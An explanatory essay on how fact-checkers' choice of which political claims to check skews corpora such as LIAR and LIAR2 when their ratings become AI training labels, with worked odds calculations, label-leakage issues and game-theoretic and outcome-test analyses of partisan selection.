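# Selection effects in fact-checked claim corpora and their use as AI training labels

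## How does a politician's statement become a training label?

A fact-checked claim corpus is a dataset of statements, each with the verdict a fact-checking organisation gave it. Many of the statements come from PolitiFact, an American site that began in 2007 as a Florida newspaper's election-year project and now belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. Researchers copy statements and verdicts from such sites and use them as examples of true and false speech to train or test AI models. They do this because judging a political claim takes reporting skill that ordinary data labellers lack, and fact-checkers have already published many thousands of judgements.

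Fact-checkers select statements for journalistic reasons rather than at random, and they leave most political speech unchecked. Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, examined a dataset of 8,946 sentences from presidential debates and Donald Trump's speeches. FactCheck.org, another American fact-checker, had checked 282 of them, about 3 percent.

A corpus built this way shows how often fact-checkers check each party and each party's false share, the fraction of its checked claims that they rated false. Because the corpus leaves out unchecked statements, it does not show the base rate of falsehood, the fraction of everything a party says that is false.

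Many people make decisions about a politician's statement before it becomes a training label. In June 2015, for example, Trump opened his presidential campaign with a speech in which he complained that gross domestic product had been "below zero" in the last quarter, and added that it is never below zero. PolitiFact gave the remark its lowest rating. Two years later, *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a widely used dataset of PolitiFact claims, and included the remark as a sample row.

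### How fact-checkers choose

PolitiFact's staff look through speeches, press releases, advertisements and interview transcripts every day. *Principles of PolitiFact*, by the site's founding editor (Adair, 2013), lists the questions they ask about a statement they might check. Does it rest on a verifiable fact? Might it leave a misleading impression? Is it significant, or only a slip of the tongue? Will other people repeat it? Would a typical person hear it and wonder whether it is true? Trump's remark does well on all of these. The government publishes the growth figures, Trump was running for president, and the word "never" would make many people want to check the figures.

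Choosing only checkable claims skews a corpus by itself, because it excludes opinions and much hyperbole. *Our Methodology*, from the smaller American site Check Your Fact, lists searching transcripts for words like "billion" and "percent" among its tips, since claims often rest on statistics. A politician who talks in numbers therefore gives fact-checkers more to check than one who talks about values, regardless of how honest either is.

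Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 debunking articles that more than 20 organisations in eight countries published during 2022. A claim first had to meet three conditions: it had to be checkable in principle, the data and resources to check it had to exist, and it had to have spread already, because fact-checking an obscure falsehood would give it a bigger audience. Fact-checkers then applied ordinary news factors, such as timeliness and the prominence of the speaker. Organisations differed moderately in their priorities. Independent fact-checkers gave particular weight to requests from users, while newspaper and broadcast desks and the global news agencies gave more weight to timeliness. Because the articles are debunkings, they contain little information about the true claims that fact-checkers examined but did not pursue, so they give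 only a partial account of selection.

Requests from the public matter more at some sites than at others. Glenn Kessler, who ran the Washington Post's Fact Checker column, told readers in 2013 that he would rely on them for tips about erroneous claims. Snopes, which checks rumours of all kinds, chooses claims based on what people type into its search engine, send in, or ask about on social media, and its staff say they avoid judging whether a claim is important. The selection then depends on readers' hunches instead of editors', and readers presumably write in about things they doubt.

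Fact-checkers can also choose claims based on possible harm. Cunliffe-Jones (2026) developed a model for estimating whether a piece of false or misleading information is likely to cause specific consequences, to help fact-checkers decide what to check first. The model starts with claims that somebody already believes are false.

Suspicion that a claim is wrong needs the closest attention of all the criteria, because it is a guess at the verdict. Adair said on C-SPAN in August 2009, in remarks that the University of Minnesota blog Smart Politics later quoted, that his staff check what makes them curious, and that if "we think that an elected official or talk show host is wrong", they check it. PolitiFact's published criteria have since moved towards that description. Adair's 2013 list included the question about misleading impressions. Under the later list, in PolitiFact's *The Principles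 of the Truth-O-Meter*, staff consider whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong.

FactCheck.org's writers typically pursue only false claims, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, which draws on fieldwork by the journalism scholar Lucas Graves. When they find that a claim is true, they often drop it and move on to another. Allein and Moens point out that if a speaker answers FactCheck.org's first query with good evidence, the claim won't appear in a dataset built from the site.

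The selection ratio measures the strength of this pull. It is how many times more likely fact-checkers are to check a false statement than a true one from the same party. Editors' descriptions of their habits aren't enough to estimate the ratio, or even to establish how far those habits determine what gets published, since PolitiFact clearly publishes more than debunkings. In Wang's data, each rating from True down to False has more than 2,000 statements, and the lowest rating, Pants on Fire, has 1,050. The selection ratio could still be large despite this roughly even spread, because nobody counted the true statements that PolitiFact's staff heard and chose not to check.

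PolitiFact's editors also say that they do not check the parties equally. Hine (2025), in *‘How about a little less Trump?’*, was answering readers, one of whom wanted less about Trump, whom PolitiFact had checked more than 1,000 times since 2011. She wrote that the staff try to choose from all sides "without keeping count", and that they more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. Holan (2018), writing as the site's editor in *PolitiFact is not biased*, defended the staff's tendency to check a person or party more when they make a series of inaccurate statements, and to check more accurate opponents less.

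Focusing on the governing party means checking different politicians when an election changes who governs. Focusing on politicians with a record of inaccuracy can reinforce itself regardless of who governs, because much of what an editor knows about a politician's accuracy comes from earlier fact-checks. Politicians with bad records are checked more often and so supply more rows to the corpus. This is fine for readers who want to know about those politicians, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the rows as a representative sample.

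Graves argued in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2013 that one could still reason from such data with care. Fact-checkers skip self-evidently true claims, avoid claims they cannot check, and favour those that stand out. Their ratings can therefore help identify flagrant disregard of established facts, but they are a poor measure of political speech in general. Graves quoted Adair's defence that PolitiFact's staff are journalists, not social scientists.

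Journalists also differ in what they consider newsworthy. Researchers compared which sentences nine fact-checking sources had picked from four debates of the 2016 campaign. According to Allein and Moens, the sources picked 880 sentences in total, of which only one was picked by all nine.

### What the platforms pay for

Funding also affects which claims fact-checkers choose. In 2016 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched a programme that pays outside organisations to rate posts on its platforms. More than 100 organisations have taken part, and many depend on the income. The programme excludes politicians' own claims, posts and advertisements. This exemption covers candidates, office holders, many of their senior appointees, and parties and their leaders. Meta says it exempts them because it believes in free expression and respects the democratic process.

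Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau (2026), in *When politicians make claims, we are journalists*, asked European fact-checkers how they handle Meta's exemption for politicians. They interviewed 20 people in ten EU countries between April and July 2025 and drew on 23 survey responses from the EU. Many interviewees disliked the exemption. One complained that a person need only run for a county council to avoid being rated. After that interviewee's organisation objected, Meta let it rate people who had never held office, at least until an election was called. Others said they check politicians outside the contract and publish the results on their own sites, accepting that no warning label will appear on Facebook. Over 70 percent of the survey respondents who worked in the programme said their organisation checked politicians often or very often.

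A very small group self-reported that figure, and counts of published work can give a different result. Cazzamatta (2025), in *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators*, found that online rumours made up 90 to 100 percent of fact-checks at the European news agencies she studied, except Germany's dpa. One of the main reasons for picking a claim was that it had spread on Meta's platforms. So the contracts don't necessarily stop fact-checkers from checking politicians, but they pay for other work, and at some organisations that work makes up nearly all of the fact-checks.

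In the United States, Facebook and TikTok both flagged posts for PolitiFact that they believed might be inaccurate, so the platforms had already selected these claims for suspicion before an editor saw them and made a further selection. The effect is large in LIAR2, a corpus of PolitiFact claims that runs to 2023. It lists "Facebook posts" as a speaker with 2,407 ratings, of which only 74 are True or Mostly True. Meta ended the programme in the United States at the beginning of 2025 but kept it going elsewhere. American claims from 2025 onwards should therefore contain fewer posts of this kind, and will differ in mix from the older claims used to train a model.

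The dataset lists no speaker party for anonymous posts, including Facebook posts, but they can still contain a party cue. A party cue is anything in the input that reveals or suggests the party of the speaker or the target. Another of Wang's sample rows is a Facebook post claiming that newly elected Republican senators had signed a pledge to abolish food stamps. The story came from a satirical site, and PolitiFact rated it Pants on Fire. The word "Republican" appears in the text of this false claim, although Republicans did not make it.

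### How a claim gets its rating

Once PolitiFact has chosen a claim, a reporter contacts the speaker, looks for original data, talks to experts on the record and writes an article with a proposed rating. The scale, which the site calls the Truth-O-Meter, has six steps:

- **True**: accurate, with nothing significant missing.
- **Mostly True**: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information.
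- **Half True**: partly accurate, but short of important details or out of context.
- **Mostly False**: some element of truth, but silent on critical facts that would change the impression. Until July 2011 the name was Barely True, and LIAR keeps the old name.
- **False**: not accurate.
- **Pants on Fire**: not accurate, and ridiculous besides.

Three editors, not the reporter, discuss the claim and decide its rating by majority vote. They consider whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker supplied evidence, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements before. Graves sat in on 25 of these meetings, according to Ballotpedia. Most lasted 10 to 15 minutes and ended in a unanimous vote, but some took hours, and once the organisers had to replace a panellist who could not decide.

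Two of PolitiFact's rules affect what a rating means as a label. The burden of proof is on the speaker, so a rating can partly reflect how well a politician's office documents its claims. And when a statement contains several assertions, the editors rate it as a whole. Trump's remark contained two, and his complaint about the last quarter had some basis, since the official estimate at the time showed a small contraction in the first quarter of 2015. The explanation that accompanies the remark in LIAR deals only with "never". Growth had been below zero 42 times over 68 years, and that error decided the rating for the whole statement.

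The Washington Post Fact Checker used a scale that mostly distinguished degrees of inaccuracy. One Pinocchio meant some shading of the facts, which Kessler said readers could take as "mostly true". Two meant significant omissions or exaggerations, with or without a factual error. Three meant a significant error or obvious contradiction, and four meant a "whopper". A true claim received a separate Geppetto check mark. Kessler also warned that a politician who kept repeating a debunked figure might receive more Pinocchios for it, so the rating depended partly on the speaker's conduct after the first check, and the same statement could be rated differently on different dates.

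Snopes uses a scale closer to PolitiFact's, from True to False with Mixture in the middle, but it also has verdicts outside that scale, such as Unproven, Miscaptioned and Labeled Satire. The food-stamp story that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire would fit Labeled Satire. A dataset builder who merges the two sites' ratings has to decide whether satire counts as false.

FactCheck.org refuses to use a rating scale. Its former director Brooks Jackson called ratings subjective and gave the example of a senator who said that a majority of Americans are conservative. The poll behind the claim put conservatives at 40 percent, ahead of moderates and liberals but well short of a majority. PolitiFact rated the statement Mostly True and later changed the rating to Half True. Jackson would have called it false and then explained what the senator got right. All three verdicts are defensible, but any cutoff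 between true and false would give at least two of them opposite labels. A program that copied PolitiFact's first rating would also have missed the change.

### From website to dataset

After publication, the claim is on a public page with a rating, a date, the speaker's name and an article, in a form that a program can copy. Five corpora appear often in this field, and they differ in more than size.

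| Corpus | Size | Where the claims come from | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR (2017) | 12,836 | PolitiFact, mainly 2007–2016 | PolitiFact's six ratings |
| LIAR-PLUS (2018) | the LIAR statements | the same | the same, with sentences from the fact-check articles |
| LIAR2 (2024) | about 23,000 | PolitiFact, 2007–2023 | PolitiFact's six ratings |
| AVeriTeC (2023) | 4,568 | 50 fact-checking organisations | supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking |
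| FACTors (2025) | about 118,000 | 39 fact-checking organisations, 1995–2025 | the organisations' own verdicts |

Wang collected LIAR through PolitiFact's public data feed. Of the 12,836 statements, 5,687 come from Republicans and 4,150 from Democrats. Another 2,185, including Facebook posts, have no party affiliation. The statements average about 18 words. Each row also lists the subject, the setting, and the speaker's job, home state and party.

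PolitiFact runs a second meter, the Flip-O-Meter, which rates whether a politician has been consistent on an issue. Adair said explicitly that the rating is not a judgement on changing one's mind. Wang found these ratings in the feed and merged them into LIAR's truth scale, converting a full flop to false, a half flip to half-true, and no flip to true. So some of LIAR's "false" rows record a politician who changed position but may have said nothing untrue.

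Wang checked the labels by reading a random sample of the articles to see whether he agreed with the reporters' analysis, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Its maximum is 1, so 0.82 is high. The test shows that someone who reads PolitiFact's reasoning tends to accept its conclusion. It would be a harder test to have a second fact-checker rate the statements without seeing PolitiFact's analysis. Neither test addresses which statements were included in the dataset.

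LIAR-PLUS adds to LIAR's statements the sentences in which PolitiFact's journalists justify each verdict. Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) describe the dataset in *Where is your Evidence* and used a program to extract these sentences. A model trained with them performs better, on both six labels and two, as one would hope when the input includes the fact-checker's reasoning. But in ordinary use, the model would have to classify claims that nobody has checked yet, for which no such sentences exist.

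LIAR2 also includes the explanations, with words such as "true" and "false" deleted so that they don't reveal the label. But the label still leaks through the tally of the speaker's ratings in each row, which is the total at the time of collection, whatever the date of the statement. A remark that Barack Obama made in October 2008 comes with the same 603 ratings as one from November 2013. A model given this column therefore receives information about the speaker's later ratings, as well as the rating it is supposed to predict. The original LIAR has a milder form of the problem, and Wang told users to subtract the current label before using the tally.

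AVeriTeC and FACTors include claims from fact-checkers besides PolitiFact. AVeriTeC's annotators worked through questions and answers using evidence from the web, then gave each claim one of four labels. Those labels are one step further from the fact-checkers' ratings, but fact-checkers still chose the claims. FACTors gathers English-language verdicts from across the profession, so a user who wants a single scale has to convert dozens of organizations' ratings to it. That conversion is itself a source of error, as the Washington Post's Pinocchio ratings suggest.

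### Six ratings into two labels

Many uses need only two labels. True and Mostly True form one group, and Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire form the other. A dataset builder could put Half True claims in either group or leave them out.

PolitiFact's definitions do little to separate Half True from Mostly False. A Half True statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details, while a Mostly False one has an element of truth but ignores critical facts. Both definitions fit a statement that is accurate but misleading because of what it omits, so the rating depends on how much the omission matters to three editors. Their decision affects many rows in LIAR, where Half True makes up between 16 and 21 percent of the data, based on the range of counts that Wang reports.

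The effect need not be the same for both parties. Eric Ostermeier, the political scientist who wrote the Smart Politics analysis, tallied PolitiFact's ratings of current and former officeholders from January 2010 to January 2011, 191 statements by Republicans and 179 by Democrats. Half True went to 30 of the Republican statements and 59 of the Democratic ones. His counts give three quite different datasets, depending on what a builder does with those 89 rows:

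| Half True | Republican false share | Democratic false share | Republican share of all "false" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts as true | 52.9% | 24.6% | 69.7% |
| left out | 62.7% | 36.7% | 69.7% |
| counts as false | 68.6% | 57.5% | 56.0% |

Counting Half True as false instead of true shrinks the gap between the parties' false shares from 28 percentage points to 11, though no rating changes. It also raises the share of the two parties' statements labeled false from 39 percent to 63 percent. These figures cover 13 months of one site's output, and the parties' shares of Half True will differ in other periods. A false share means little unless the reader knows how Half True was counted, and models trained on "PolitiFact labels" in different papers may have been trained on different labels.

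### What the model receives

In the training dataset, Trump's remark is a line of text labeled "false", sometimes with his name, party and past ratings attached. Developers commonly train two kinds of model on such entries.

A classifier is a model trained to assign statements labels such as true or false. During training, it predicts a label for each row, and the training algorithm adjusts it to reduce mismatches between its predictions and the stored labels. The model uses any feature of the input that helps predict those labels.

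A reward model scores answers, and a developer then trains a language model to produce answers that score higher. To build a reward model from a fact-checked corpus, the developer trains it to score statements labeled "true" above those labeled "false".

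## How can the choice of claims change the party balance of true and false examples?

If every rating is accurate, only the choice of claims can make a corpus differ from the speech it came from, and simple algebra gives the size of the difference.

### The odds identity

A party's base rate of falsehood, *b*, is the fraction of its statements that are false. Its selection ratio, *s*, is the fraction of its false statements that fact-checkers check divided by the fraction of its true statements that they check.

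Odds are more convenient here than percentages. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a party that says false things 20 percent of the time has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For each party:

*odds that a checked claim is false = b/(1 − b) × s*

If a party makes N statements and a fraction b of them are false, it makes N × b false statements and N × (1 − b) true ones. Multiplying each number by the fraction that fact-checkers check gives the number of false and true examples in the corpus. When the false count is divided by the true count, N cancels, and so does the overall amount of checking. If fact-checkers double their output but choose claims in the same way, the corpus doubles in size and the false share stays the same.

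The base rate *b* and the selection ratio *s* must describe the same pool of statements. If *b* covers only verifiable statements, *s* must too, and if Half True counts as false among the ratings, it must also count as false in the base rate. The selection ratio also covers every stage of selection before publication. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* notes that fact-checkers do not publish the results of every investigation. If they are twice as likely to investigate a false statement as a true one, and twice as likely to publish a finding that a statement is false as a finding that it is true, the selection ratio is 4.

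*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected questions that users of X put to Grok, the platform's AI assistant, about whether a post was true. Grok called 40 percent of the posts true, 38 percent false and 20 percent mixed. At PolitiFact, only 11 percent of articles carried a True or Mostly True verdict. If mixed and half-true verdicts count as false, the odds of a false verdict are about 1.4 for the posts and 8.1 at PolitiFact. If PolitiFact's editors had chosen from a pool like this one, their selection ratio would have been between 5 and 6. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the editors chose from a different pool and Grok makes mistakes. It also combines the parties.

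### Two explanations for one corpus

Suppose two parties each make 1,000 verifiable statements, and 20 percent of Party A's are false. That rate is realistic for at least Italy, where Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), working with the site Pagella Politica, found in *Fact-Checking Politicians* that 448 of 2,257 verifiable statements by politicians were incorrect. Party B could differ from Party A in either of two ways.

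| | Party A | Party B, if only selection differs | Party B, if only base rates differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements made | 200 | 200 | 360 |
| True statements made | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| False statements checked | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| True statements checked | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Selection ratio | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| False share | 50% | 69% | 69% |

In the middle column, both parties are equally truthful, but fact-checkers are more likely to check Party B's false claims than the other party's. In the right-hand column, fact-checkers treat the parties alike, and 36 percent of Party B's claims are false. Both cases produce the same 210 rows, with Party B supplying half of the true examples and 90 of the 130 false ones.

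The ratings are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can tell the cases apart. Collecting more ratings doesn't help. Knowing how much each party said doesn't help either, since fact-checkers checked 130 of Party B's 1,000 statements in both cases. The missing number is how many of Party B's 870 unchecked statements were false, which is 110 in one case and 270 in the other.

Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as arising when a prior decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medicine has an older name, verification bias, for the same problem when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients. Researchers usually assume that, among cases with the same recorded features, the missing labels are missing at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic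 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers under that assumption, but only partial ones when the decision-maker uses information that is not in the data. Editors who check what sounds wrong to them are using such information. The checks alone show that at least 90 of Party B's 1,000 statements were false and at least 40 were true, so its base rate of false statements is between 9 and 96 percent.

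Having several decision-makers can help, because one may label a case that another passed over. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) analyzes this for settings where cases reach decision-makers more or less at random, whereas fact-checking sites pick their own cases. Even in those settings, the paper describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong.

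Checking the same number of claims from each party doesn't solve the problem either. An editor could check exactly 100 claims from each and find 50 false ones from Party A and 69 from Party B. If 20 percent of each party's claims are false, the selection ratios are still 4 and about 9. *Fact checks focus on famous politicians not partisans* (2025) reports that fact-checkers did not check Republicans in Congress more often than Democrats, but that finding doesn't determine the selection ratios.

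To measure a selection ratio, researchers need a list of true and false statements compiled without looking at what fact-checkers did. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, used an independent list, but it contained no true statements. They started from 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that spread on Twitter around the 2022 midterm elections, then searched for fact-checks of each. Fact-checkers had covered 59 of the 113 right-leaning rumours (52 percent) and 4 of the 19 left-leaning ones (21 percent). The gap shrank once the researchers accounted for the type of claim. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only 6 of 32 about voter suppression.

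Even taken at face value, these figures aren't selection ratios, because the study didn't count true claims. If fact-checkers were also two and a half times as likely to check true claims from the right as from the left, the two parties' selection ratios would be equal, and checking would not distort their false shares relative to each other.

### PolitiFact from 2009 to 2013

In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) examined PolitiFact ratings from Barack Obama's first term, taken from an existing dataset. They had an OpenAI model assign each speaker to a party and dropped speakers without one. PolitiFact had checked about 2,200 Republican claims and 1,200 Democratic ones. With Half True counted as false, 69% of the Republican claims and 56% of the Democratic ones were rated false.

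A classifier trained on these claims would get roughly 1,520 false examples from Republicans and 670 from Democrats. The true examples are much closer to even, at about 680 from Republicans and 530 from Democrats.

Expressed as odds, the false shares are 2.23 for Republicans and 1.27 for Democrats, which differ by a factor of about 1.75. Differences in base rates, selection, or both could explain that factor. If the Democratic base rate were 20 percent, the Democratic selection ratio would be 5.1. The table shows what the Republican figures would then have to be.

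| Republican base rate | Republican selection ratio |
|---|---|
| 15% | 12.6 |
| 20% | 8.9 |
| 25% | 6.7 |
| 30% | 5.2 |
| 40% | 3.3 |

The 15, 20, 30 and 40 percent rows all fit the data equally well, but the debate is usually between the middle two. Critics who think PolitiFact went looking for Republican falsehoods have the 20 percent row in mind, and defenders who think there were more of them to find have the 30 percent row in mind. At 15 percent, Republicans would be the more truthful party, and the selection of claims would have made them look like the less truthful one. At 40 percent, PolitiFact would have been less likely to pick a Republican falsehood than a Democratic one, and its ratings would understate the real gap.

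### Can incentives settle it?

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois ask what motivates fact-checkers. If different motives would lead to different published results, the results might reveal the motive. Their model is a game with two politicians, a fact-checker and voters, and it derives the players' behavior from their payoffs rather than from guesses about editors' characters.

One politician is a Democrat and the other is a Republican. On each issue, chance decides whether both have a true fact to report or only one does. A politician with a true fact reports it. A politician without one can admit this or invent something. If one admits it, the other's claim must be true and there is nothing to check. If both make claims, the fact-checker picks one and reveals whether it is true. Then the voters choose. They want a politician with a true fact, though a random swing in popularity also affects the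 result.

A politician gains 1 by winning the election. If the fact-checker catches a politician inventing a fact, that politician loses the election and also incurs a "shame cost". A neutral fact-checker gains 1 for exposing a false fact from either side, and nothing for confirming a true one.

Such a fact-checker must find the same share of false claims from both parties. Suppose he always checked the Republican. She would stop inventing facts because she would always be caught, while the Democrat, who would never be checked, would invent them whenever she needed to. The fact-checker would then do better by checking the Democrat, so always checking the Republican can't be a stable strategy. For the same reason, neither can always checking the Democrat. He must therefore be willing to check either of them, and he is willing only if their claims are equally likely to be false.

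Suppose the Republican lacks a true fact on 60 percent of issues and the Democrat on 20 percent, with a shame cost of 0.05. Under the paper's formulas, the Democrat invents a fact every time she lacks a true one, or on 20 percent of issues. The Republican invents one only a third of the time she lacks a true one, which is also 20 percent of issues. A third of each side's reported facts are false. The fact-checker picks the Republican 83 percent of the time, because she would invent more facts if she were checked less often.

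In this model, a neutral fact-checker may check Republicans far more often than Democrats, but won't find a larger share of their checked claims to be false. PolitiFact did find a larger share, so the authors consider two kinds of bias.

A mildly biased fact-checker wants only to expose falsehoods, but values exposing one party's more. Suppose exposing a false claim by the Democrat is worth twice as much to him as exposing one by the Republican. He will then check both politicians only if the Democrat's claims are false half as often as the Republican's. The Democrat therefore ends up with the better record, even though the bias is against Democrats. An innocent explanation that has been suggested for this bias is that PolitiFact's readers lean left and hear more from Democrats, so correcting Democrats may serve them better.

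A strongly biased fact-checker wants to expose the Republican's false claims and confirm the Democrat's true ones. Suppose he values a confirmation two-thirds as much as an exposure. With the same politicians as before, the three fact-checkers publish the following.

| Fact-checker | Checks that go to the Republican | Republican false share | Democratic false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 83% | 33% | 33% |
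| Mild bias against the Democrat | 77% | 50% | 25% |
| Strong bias for the Democrat | 77% | 50% | 25% |

One of the two biased fact-checkers favours Republicans and the other is biased against them, but their output is the same. Like PolitiFact, both check Republicans more often and rate a higher share of their checked claims false. Neither a strong bias in favour of Republicans nor a mild bias against them can produce this pattern.

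Both explanations also require the Republican to lack true facts more often, so in this model even the pro-Democratic explanation includes an underlying difference between the parties. The paper acknowledges this requirement for the mild bias but says that the strong one works without it. Its proof suggests otherwise, because it requires a Democrat who invents a fact every time she lacks one, and the Republican can have a higher false share than that Democrat only by lacking facts more often.

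### How far to trust the model

The conclusion that PolitiFact was not neutral depends on the model's assumptions, and some hold up better than others.

The model treats PolitiFact as the only fact-checker, which is a tolerable simplification for these years because PolitiFact published three times as many articles as rivals such as FactCheck.org. It also treats each party as a single politician, which is less tolerable because it leaves out contests within a party. In 2011 and 2012 only the Republicans had a contested presidential primary, which gave PolitiFact a large supply of Republican candidates attacking Obama and each other.

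The result also requires politicians to respond to scrutiny. Mattozzi and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 55 mid-ranking Italian members of parliament. Each week for ten weeks, they randomly picked one who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and Pagella Politica published a fact-check of it. The fact-checked politicians then made fewer incorrect statements, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. They said less or made statements that nobody could verify, rather than making more correct ones.

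This supports the assumption for individuals. But Mattozzi and colleagues found no sign that fact-checking a politician changed how party colleagues behaved, and the equal-shares result applies to parties only if it does. If PolitiFact checks one Republican senator and only that senator becomes more careful, heavy checking of Republicans may not bring the party's false share down to the Democrats' level. The experiment covered only ten fact-checked politicians in one country, so it can't rule out a weaker effect on colleagues.

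In the model, the false shares don't change if some politicians care less about being caught, because the fact-checker chooses based on how likely each fact is to be false, not on how much exposure hurts. The neutral fact-checker's problem remains even if one politician enjoys being caught. Depending on who lacks facts more often, either the false shares stay equal or the fact-checker checks that politician every time.

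The assumption that at least one side has a true fact causes a different problem. Two competing facts are then never both false, so the two sides' false shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent, but PolitiFact's add up to 125 percent. The model can therefore reproduce which side's share is larger but not the size of the shares, at least while Half True counts as false. The paper also considers a version in which both politicians may lack a true fact. A neutral fact-checker still finds equal shares in that version, but the paper doesn't work out the results for biased fact-checkers.

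The most serious problem with the model is that its fact-checker chooses between politicians without knowing which facts look doubtful. Among the facts he might check, a false one from a given politician is as likely to be picked as a true one, so the selection ratio is 1. The model excludes picking claims of differing likelihood for each side, on the grounds that this would violate fact-checkers' guidelines. Yet PolitiFact's published criteria include whether a statement sounds wrong, and Louis-Sidois, in *Both Judge and Party?*, found that French fact-checkers' political content reflects the slant of the media outlets they belong to. A fact-checker can apply the "sounds wrong" criterion to both parties in good faith and still end up with a different selection ratio for each.

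### The average claim and the marginal claim

Economists who study discrimination have also dealt with this problem. In an outcome test, which Gary Becker introduced in 1957, they compare the results of decisions across groups. For instance, if Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard.

*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) applies much the same reasoning as the fact-checking model to police searches on a Maryland highway. Police who want only to find drugs will search whichever group is more likely to carry them. Drivers in that group will then carry drugs less often, until searches succeed at the same rate for each group. Police found drugs in 34 percent of searches of Black drivers and 32 percent of searches of white drivers, although they searched Black drivers far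 more often. Knowles, Persico and Todd concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. Police found drugs in only 11 percent of searches of Hispanic drivers, which by the same reasoning suggests prejudice against them.

Later work showed how much the conclusion depends on the model. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Dharmapala and Ross, 2003) took into account that police never see many potential offenders and that offences differ in severity. The same Maryland data were then consistent with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or reverse discrimination, depending on which equilibrium held. PolitiFact's staff likewise never hear most of what politicians say. Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) showed that even a decision-maker with no wish to discriminate should accept different outcomes across groups when committing to a policy in advance, knowing that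 people will adapt to it.

Outcome tests also have a purely statistical problem, which arises even if nobody adapts to anything. Fairness concerns the marginal cases, which only just meet the decision-maker's threshold, but an outcome test measures the average of all the cases above it. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, give the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. One group of borrowers repays 71 percent of the time and the other 64 percent, although both faced the same threshold, because the first group has more applicants well above it.

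Selecting claims that seem likely to be false can give two equally truthful parties different shares of false examples. Suppose an editor checks any claim that seems at least 50 percent likely to be false. Two parties each make 1,000 statements, 200 of them false, and 100 statements from each party meet this threshold. Party A's 100 are borderline, and 60 turn out to be false. Party B's are flagrant, and 90 turn out to be false. The editor has no preference between the parties and checks the same number of claims from each, but the false shares are 60 and 90 percent, and the selection ratios are 6 and 36, because Party B's falsehoods are easier to spot.

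Gaebler and Goel propose comparing both decision rates and outcomes, and inferring a double standard only when both indicate a lower bar for the same group. If PolitiFact had a lower bar for checking Republicans, one would expect it to check a larger fraction of their statements and find a smaller share of them false. It checked more Republican statements and found a larger share false, so the test is inconclusive. Strictly, the test can't be applied at all, because nobody knows what fraction of each party's statements PolitiFact checked. The test can also fail when the decision-maker finds one group harder to judge than the other. In Gaebler and Goel's counterexample, a bank applies the same 50 percent bar to both groups but lends to fewer members of one group and gets repaid more often by them, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination.

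A more direct approach is to compare marginal cases, which the decision-maker could have decided either way. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* explains what one can learn from comparing such cases across races. For fact-checkers, the marginal cases would be the claims that editors almost decided not to check.

The average case is sometimes a good guide to the marginal one. *Eliminating Racial Disparities in Vehicle Searches* compared state troopers who search drivers at different rates, and found that troopers who search twice as often find contraband twice as often, so their extra searches were about as productive as the rest. A similar study of PolitiFact would need records of which claims each editor considered. It would then need to compare, separately for each party, editors who check many of those claims with editors who check few.

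## Do fact-checkers treat the parties differently when they choose claims?

Few researchers have had records of the claims that editors considered and dropped, so most have worked from published fact-checks. Some counted how often fact-checkers checked each party, while others compared the ratings each party's checked claims received. Much of the apparent disagreement between their results comes from treating counts and ratings as the same measurement.

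### Tallies of PolitiFact's ratings

For Smart Politics, Ostermeier tallied PolitiFact's ratings of officeholders from a larger set of 511 statements rated in 2010 and January 2011. PolitiFact had checked the two parties' officeholders about equally often, but it rated 39 percent of the Republican statements and 12 percent of the Democratic ones False or Pants on Fire, its two lowest ratings. Ostermeier found it especially odd that PolitiFact had mostly faulted the party out of power, since Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress for nearly the whole period.

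He also tallied more than 80 statements by commentators and ideological groups, where the gap was much smaller. PolitiFact gave its three lowest ratings to half of the conservative statements and 41 percent of the liberal ones. It gave its two lowest ratings to slightly more of the liberal statements, 31 percent against 29 percent. This is some evidence against ideological hostility, since an editor who wanted to embarrass conservatives would presumably have targeted talk show hosts too, but 80 statements are too few to settle the matter.

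Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from nearly identical ratios. According to Graves in the Columbia Journalism Review, the political scientist John Sides tallied a few dozen ratings of claims about health care reform in 2009 and found that Republican statements received the two lowest ratings almost three times as often as Democratic ones, roughly the ratio Ostermeier found. Sides concluded that opponents of the reform had been more dishonest than its supporters, while Ostermeier suspected PolitiFact of targeting Republicans. By 2013 Sides doubted that anyone could learn much about either party's truthfulness from such data.

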